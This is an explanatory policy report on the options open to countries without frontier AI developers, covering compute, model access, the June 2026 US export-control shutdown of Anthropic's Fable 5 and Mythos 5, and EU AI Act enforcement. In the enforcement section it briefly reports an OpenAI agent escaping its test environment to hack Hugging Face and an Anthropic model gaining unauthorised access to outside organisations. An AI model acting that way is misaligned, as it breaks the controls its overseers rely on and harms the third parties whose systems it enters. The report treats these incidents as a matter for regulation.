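# Regulate, secure access or build: how countries without frontier AI developers can share in the benefits of advanced AI

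## What choice does a country without a frontier AI developer face?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, analyse and operate a computer across many subjects. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, are headquartered in the United States and China. A "non-leading country" is any other country, rich or poor. People in these countries use frontier models at work and live with the effects, while companies and governments abroad decide how to make the models, what to charge and whom to serve.

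A country without a frontier AI developer can regulate foreign models, try to secure access to them, or build its own. How much each option can help depends a good deal on how models are made and how they reach users.

### How a frontier model is made and supplied

Developers first train a model by running enormous collections of text, images and other data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a neural network. These strengths, called weights, are in effect the model, so anyone with the weights file and suitable machines can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts, describes how developers then refine the model with human feedback and with practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. It puts the cost of developing a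 leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The machines cost more than that, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size at the frontier this year, requires three to five billion dollars of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, also uses chips. Newer models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each question takes more computation. A country that never trains a model therefore still needs compute (chips and data centres), either its own or someone else's. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China, with the remaining tenth mostly in Europe. Only 32 countries host data centres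 specifically for AI.

A model can reach a country in four forms, and they differ most in who can take it away again.

| Form of access | What the user holds | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, such as a chatbot on a phone | An account | The supplier, the supplier's government, the app store, or the user's own government |
| API access: a customer's software sends requests over the internet to a model on computers the supplier controls | A contract and a password | The supplier, its government, and any cloud company in between |
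| Downloadable weights (an open-weight model) | The model itself | Nobody, for copies already downloaded; the developer can withhold the next version |
| A closed model that the supplier installs in a domestic data centre | A licence, and machines on home soil | The supplier, by ending the licence or the updates; its government, by ordering it to do so |

Businesses and ministries usually reach the best models through an API, which is also the easiest route to cut off. In June 2026, for example, a US government order led the American developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone.

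By contrast, no developer or government can recall downloaded weights. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that their design and training choices are fixed at release, and that the developer can hardly trace the copies. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) argues against treating open weights as full independence, partly because users still depend on whoever makes the next version. Weights are also useless without machines to run them on. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, and not to count on a download site staying open.

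The domestic copy of a closed model is harder to judge, partly because of how companies sell it. Strictly, sovereign AI is AI that a state can develop, run or control without depending on a foreign government or company. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, and vendors use it more loosely still. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports a Stanford study of sovereign AI offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, which found that buyers gained control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology. If the operator is American, even control over jurisdiction is incomplete, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel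 companies with US headquarters to hand over data they store abroad, as Chatham House notes.

### Which countries are on the outside

France and Canada come closest to being exceptions, because Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold from a Californian statute, 10^26 computing operations in training, and find that by outside estimates both companies were below it at the end of July 2026. Training compute is a rough test, because developers now get much of their improvement from later refinement and from longer computation when a model is used. But Mistral's own claims also suggest that it is behind the frontier. When it introduced Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026, it compared the model mainly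 with other open-weight models and claimed to surpass frontier models only in some domains. Its sales pitch is aimed at businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a funding round of €3 billion, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026. Cohere is seeking scale by merger. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the two companies signed an agreement in September to combine. The merged company would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Regulators had yet to approve the deal.

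Google DeepMind poses the reverse problem. It works at the frontier and has its head office in London, but it belongs to an American company. Britain can tax the laboratory and regulate its work, but the parent company decides which countries get the models and on what terms, subject to US export law. Schwab and colleagues list the United Kingdom among the jurisdictions without a frontier developer. That seems right in terms of who controls supply, although Britain, unlike most of the others, has many people who know how to develop frontier AI.

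Non-leading countries have very unequal influence over AI. A middle power is one whose market, industry or diplomacy gives it some influence over how companies supply AI or how people use it. The European Union has a market that American technology companies do not want to lose. Japan, South Korea and several European states make memory chips, lithography machines and materials that the whole industry depends on. National income is a poor guide to which countries are middle powers. Schwab and colleagues include Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample.

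Most low-income countries have much less to bargain with. Song and colleagues count roughly 160 countries with no AI data centre, many of which would struggle to power one or borrow cheaply to build it. Their languages also make up very little of the data that developers train on. English accounts for nearly half of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages used for training, while even Arabic, a major language, accounts for less than 1 per cent. A small, poor country can often realistically expect only a consumer app or an API on the supplier's standard terms, and a supplier that dislikes the country's rules would lose little by leaving.

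### Three courses and what they compete for

A country can regulate models that companies have built elsewhere by attaching legal conditions, such as tests before sale, duties to report serious accidents, and bans on certain uses. It can secure access by making the supply harder to interrupt, whether through a contract, an agreement with a frontier state, or several suppliers and a fallback. It can also build, which ranges from inexpensive projects, such as adapting an open-weight model to a national language, to expensive ones, such as training a rival to the best American models.

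Woodward and Rogoyski give order-of-magnitude cost estimates. Adapting an existing model costs single-digit millions of dollars. Independent testing, including trained staff, costs tens of millions a year, and domestic computing hardware to run models for government and critical services costs tens to low hundreds of millions. Many middle powers could afford all of these together. Training a frontier model costs billions, and more each year, so a government that attempts it will probably have little left for the other measures.

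Staff may be the tighter limit. Someone who can test a model for dangerous capabilities could also run a national computing cluster or help train a domestic model, and a frontier developer will pay them far more than a ministry can. A small country may have only a few dozen such people to share among its regulator, buyers and laboratories.

A country also needs goodwill, above all in Washington. The United Arab Emirates obtained access to advanced American compute by accepting US export controls and limits on its work with China, which reduced its freedom to build with others. Such conditions may be getting stricter. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, a US-led pact on AI supply chains. Under the draft, members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department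 would send the letter. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says the wording is broad enough to cover joint projects among middle powers, even projects unrelated to China, and that a serious joint effort could lead Washington to threaten new licence conditions on chips.

The courses can also help one another. A team that tests models gives a regulator evidence and gives a ministry some idea of what it is paying for. Domestic computers running an open-weight model keep essential services going if a foreign supplier stops supplying them, so the government can bargain with less fear of the outcome. A purchasing rule that hospital systems must stay under domestic legal control can create customers for domestic suppliers. Brookings criticizes the European habit of relying on law alone, arguing that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management." That is a little unfair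 to regulation, which Brookings also credits with changing how large American companies behave, but a rule cannot supply a model.

Analysts disagree about how much weight to put on each course. IPPR's *Locked in*, a British study from November 2026, describes one camp that would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms available, and another that would build technology that other countries come to depend on. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, think the answer depends on two things no government controls: how fast the frontier moves, and the size of the "frontier premium", the practical advantage of the best models over open-weight or other cheap ones. Losing access to the best models would be a nuisance if the premium is small, but could set back a whole economy if it is large and growing.

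### Five concerns

Any of these courses, and any international proposal to share AI, has to address the concerns of non-leading countries. Five come up often.

1. Being cut off. A supplier or its government ends the service, perhaps within days, and whatever runs on it stops. IPPR now considers this a realistic possibility for critical systems in Britain, a close American ally.
2. Being overcharged or rationed. The service continues, but a few sellers set the price and the quantity. Governments can ration too. A US rule of January 2025 gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The next administration withdrew it before its main obligations took effect.
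3. Having no say in how models are made. Developers choose the training data, the languages that get attention and the requests a model will refuse, and they answer mainly to their owners, their largest customers and their home government.
4. Bearing harms from models one cannot inspect. A fault that arises in training goes wherever the model goes. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a long-standing European objection to closed models whose weights outsiders cannot examine and whose behaviour they cannot audit.
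5. Receiving a small share of the gains. Users may become more productive while the profits, the taxes and the best-paid jobs collect in the frontier states. Proposals for benefit sharing, meaning efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits, start from this worry.

A remedy for one of these problems can leave another unsolved. A guaranteed supply contract addresses the first but not the fourth. Open weights help with both, but anyone can remove their safeguards, which adds to the harms a country has to cope with.

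### A ministry and its hospitals

The health ministry of a middle-income country with two hundred public hospitals might want AI to draft discharge letters, summarise patient records and give doctors a second opinion on difficult cases.

A health ministry could start most quickly by using an American model over an API. It would need no data centre and few engineers, and doctors would get the best AI second opinion available. But patient records would pass through a foreign company's computers, the price could change at the next renewal, and the US government could suddenly order the company to cut off the service. The company might also offer to run its model on computers in the capital. This would keep records in the country but cost more, and the company would still control the licence and the updates.

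The ministry could keep using an open-weight model on its own machines despite any dispute with a supplier, and engineers could adapt it to the national language and local medical forms for a few million dollars. The ministry would have to buy the chips, keep them running day and night, and take responsibility for the model's mistakes. The model might also be weaker on the rare diseases where doctors most want help. Training a national medical model to frontier standard would cost more than many such ministries spend on hospitals in a year.

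A sensible ministry would probably divide the work. It could run the open-weight model domestically for the letters and summaries that every ward needs every day, and use the foreign model for second opinions, provided that doctors can manage without them for a few weeks. Song and colleagues name health care among the services that need a domestic fallback, and this arrangement provides one at a bearable cost. However, it also takes perhaps thirty skilled engineers, and the country's medical regulator wants the same engineers to test the foreign model before any doctor relies on it.

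## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Export controls are rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department lifted the order eighteen days later. Until then, export controls had mainly restricted AI chips and other hardware, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026). This order restricted access to the models themselves, and it applied to allies as well as rivals.

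### From limited release to shutdown

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company thought it too dangerous to release broadly. Attackers could use such a model to break into computers, but defenders could use it to find and repair the flaws first. Anthropic therefore gave it to a small group of companies and agencies so that they could fix their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

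*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) estimates that the EU got access about two months after the first American organisations. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an agreement from early June would also let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use the technology.

On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. The US government helped test Fable 5 before its release. According to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had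 also approved the launch.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Officials had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the workaround minor.

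The shutdown took less than five hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a log from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:58 pm, and the next attempt produced an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

The two models then came back at different times and for different people.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
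|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Glasswing partners only |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Still limited to US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed foreign partners |

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, waiving the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, therefore became available again first, to a few organisations, while the public version remained unavailable. Lutnick also kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, as quoted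 in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. But foreign institutions did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. It no longer formally needed a licence, but it evidently would not give a foreign agency access without talking to the US government first.

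### The legal basis

Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules and lists, but an is-informed letter lets it privately tell a single company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has fairly often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and a public rule often follows. Lawyers knew the device well, but they were surprised that this letter covered every foreign national.

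The letter cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules on what American companies may send abroad, allows the department to demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

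The second provision is a poor match for a worldwide ban. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis, whatever their country or purpose.

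On 18 June four members of Congress, from both parties, also raised doubts about the procedure. They sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, what criteria it would use to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

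Even if the department could control the models, Anthropic may not be exporting anything when a foreigner uses one. Sending a weights file abroad would much more clearly be an export, but with API access the weights stay with the supplier and the user receives only answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the department still has them on its website. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

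The rule for foreigners inside the United States raises a similar problem. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is such a release. The department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

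The government could reply that access to a model can be a slow way of copying it. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to something like its source code, but the regulations still exclude that version from deemed exports. This seems a good argument about the current rules, but Congress could still change them.

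No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to a note from its lawyers at Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department therefore never had to defend its reading of the law, and it could issue a similar order again. A new legal challenge might succeed, but it would probably take longer than the eighteen days this order lasted.

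### Why the order targeted foreigners

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. If that was the reason, it is strange that the order also covered Britain, Canada and Japan, and some observers looked for other motives.

Shamir thinks the government may have wanted to take Fable 5 away from everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. No federal law set out when the government could recall an AI model. Export law could restrict only foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so restricting them also removed the model from the American market.

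Others suspected retaliation. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

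The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, but none of them involves anything an allied government had done. ENISA and other foreign users lost access because of a dispute between an American company and its own government, which they had no part in and no warning of. Better relations with Washington or a better contract with Anthropic would not have preserved their access that weekend.

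### Allied reactions and the damage to Europe

The most dramatic reactions came from politicians who were not speaking for a government. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined calls for AI sovereignty. But Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak for the security risks they posed.

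The German Marshall Fund describes allied governments' reactions as mixed. Many wanted the models back, but few had an obvious way to press for their return. Within a week, more than a hundred senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. At the G7 summit in France, held while the models were off, governments also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models.

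In July the European Commission produced an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that aims to improve Europe's ability to test advanced models and to arrange secure access to them. The German Marshall Fund thinks the shutdown gave the EU a new incentive to reduce its dependence. The EU probably needed one, since according to Shamir it had scaled down its plans for large AI computing centres and repeatedly delayed its Cloud and AI Development Act.

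How much did the shutdown actually hurt? Shamir, writing one week into it, argued that Europe was not much worse off, for several reasons:

- The restriction would probably not last. It also kept foreign researchers inside Anthropic from using the models, so maintaining it would have amounted to telling the company to stop developing AI.
- Most European businesses did not need the very best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly comparable to Fable 5 and free of controls, and open-weight models were only months behind.
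- European governments had not yet built American AI deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure, as they had with American cloud services.

Shamir correctly forecast that access would return, and the rest of his argument is persuasive for June 2026. But that was an easy test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any company could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. Losing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be much more disruptive, and losing every model from a supplier would be worse still. Shamir himself expects the economic cost to grow if restrictions continue and the gap between American models and the alternatives widens.

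Cyber defence was the main exception even in June. The frontier premium is large there because a defender with a weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker with a stronger one finds. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had set back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. European defenders had waited about two months for access to Mythos and then lost it within days. Some American organisations got it back two weeks later, while the Europeans were still waiting at the start of July.

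### What took the order's place

The US government had already started planning a gentler procedure. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would work roughly as follows.

1. The government runs classified tests of a new model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence agency, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
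2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The order expressly rules out using these provisions to require a licence for new models. It does not specify who can be a trusted partner or whether a foreign organisation may apply, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the US government in court.

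OpenAI went through an early version of this process with its GPT-5.6 models. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Bloomberg counted 20 partners, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

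OpenAI publicly objected to the arrangement, arguing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including "global partners". It had accepted the limit because it considered this the surest way to a wide release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

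When Anthropic got Fable 5 back, it promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government research. It also asked for legislation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

Critics with different politics say that the voluntary system is really a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later made the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, noting that OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies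 could use the newest models early (carried by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

The critics have the stronger argument. Whatever the executive order promises, developers now know what the government can do to them if they refuse a request. For foreign governments, the informal system is in some ways harder to deal with than a licensing law, which would normally have published criteria and some means of appeal.

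The US government has not adopted a lasting policy of denying frontier AI to foreigners. It let Fable 5 return to users worldwide within three weeks and cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release even sooner. Most of the delay in both cases also affected Americans. The government still influences who gets the most capable models first. This matters most to foreign cyber defenders and testing bodies, for whom a few weeks can make a large difference.

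The rules for that early period remain unclear. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from the left and right asked for its release. Mostly large companies had seen it, while developers of open models largely had not, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Companies were competing for places on the trusted partner list without knowing how the administration chose partners, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

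Later in September the White House asked for the US to review new American models before the UK AI Security Institute tests them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and there was no sign of a published text in early December. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders do not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents American developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

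## Can a country regulate AI models that are built abroad?

When the US Commerce Department wanted to keep Fable 5 from foreigners in June 2026, it could threaten Anthropic with criminal penalties in the company's home country. No other government has that power over an American developer. Other governments have to rely mainly on controlling access to their markets and on their authority over the people and organisations in them.

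Countries can aim a rule at the company that builds a model, or at whoever sells, buys or uses it. Most regulatory tools can apply to either group.

| Tool | Aimed at the developer | Aimed at sellers, buyers and users |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Work out what harm the model could do at its worst | Work out what could go wrong in a particular bank or hospital |
| Outside evaluation | Let a regulator or independent expert test the model | Have an auditor test the finished product |
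| Incident reports | Report serious incidents involving the model | Report serious incidents in one's own service |
| Procurement terms | Supply test results in order to win public contracts | Buy only products that meet the government's conditions |
| Liability | Pay for harm that a flaw in the model causes | Pay for harm that careless use causes |
| Market ban | Withdraw the model from the country | Stop a particular use, such as making sexual deepfakes |

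Rules for developers can deal with a fault at its source. Schwab and colleagues give the example of models that can generate sexual images of children. Whether a model can do this depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but people can use it to generate the images wherever it is available. A hospital that buys the model can do little about such a fault.

Rules for foreign developers are hard to enforce. If a developer has a subsidiary or paying customers in the country, the state can fine it or ban it from selling there. If the developer has only a website, the state can block the site or ban local firms from using it, but both measures hurt the country's own population. The developer may also respond to regulation by launching late or staying away. Developers have much more reason to heed threats of fines, bans or blocking from the EU than from Peru.

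Rules on buyers and users are easier to enforce, because the state often supervises them already. In 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance that tells banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Japan sets testing requirements for generative AI through government purchasing, with another check after each major model update. In Chile, the consumer agency only recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed.

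However, a supervisor can act only in the area it already oversees. If the law requires a bank to report fraud and data breaches, the regulator may never learn of a model failure that causes neither.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets the most detailed duties for companies that build general-purpose AI (GPAI), the legal term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties apply to any company, wherever it is based, that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name, including through an API or as a download.

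The Commission normally treats a model as GPAI if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A hospital group that tunes an open-weight model to its own forms would fall far below that threshold.

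Every GPAI developer must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, on request;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU before launch, if the developer is based elsewhere.

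Developers who release a model under a genuinely free and open licence can skip the documentation and the representative, but not the copyright duties.

Developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", have stricter duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Developers must assess and reduce the risks and test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft. Open-weight models are not exempt. Schwab and colleagues note that developers do not have to use an outside tester, although the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation.

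The Act leaves most of the practical detail to a 2025 Code of Practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security. All GPAI developers must obey the Act, but only those that choose to sign the Code commit to its specific measures. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. But under the Act, only a formal European technical standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for GPAI models. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, also removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for the whole industry.

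The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Its best-known effect is to delay parts of the Act, mostly those on "high-risk" uses of AI, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties still took effect on schedule.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
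|---|---|
| GPAI duties, for models launched since 2 August 2025 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| GPAI duties, for older models | Developers have until 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | New rules apply from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
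| Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for other high-risk systems | Postponed to 2028 |

The maximum fine for a GPAI developer is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. Even that is less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in a single funding round in May. The Commission can also order a developer out of the European market, which would probably worry such a company more than a fine.

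### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after getting its powers. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their stricter duties.

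Two incidents earlier in the summer gave the Commission a harder case. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on a computer on its own, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In September a spokesman had reminded developers that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

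It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. Lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes testing, and both incidents arose in tests. The Commission could counter that its guidance tells developers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, not only from its sale or use. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a finished model but has little say over some of the most dangerous stages of its development.

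The AI Office may also be too small. In June it had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI alone by 2030. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a GPAI developer or restricted a model by early December. It has shown that it can demand answers from American companies, but not yet that it can force them to change a model.

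### Compute thresholds

Regulators need a way to decide which models warrant the strictest duties. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but its developer can estimate how much computation that will take. The EU therefore presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it.

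A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. Training it on twice as much text would put it well over. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those, so a very large model can take less compute than its size suggests.

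A fixed threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model compute for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training total.

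This is already a practical problem for higher thresholds. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took fewer. A model falls into the Korean category only if it meets this threshold, is state of the art and poses severe enough risks, so a model below 10^26 is excluded however capable it is.

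Under the EU's rule, by contrast, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. This seems the better design, since training a capable model efficiently does not by itself exempt it from the strictest duties. But designating a model requires people who can judge its capabilities, whereas anyone can check a number against a threshold.

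### What twenty jurisdictions have done

The EU is unusual in binding developers at all. Schwab and colleagues studied it together with nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, ranging from Japan and Britain to Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 five researchers searched official laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on GPAI in four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks;
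- evaluating models and checking claims about them;
- banning certain uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

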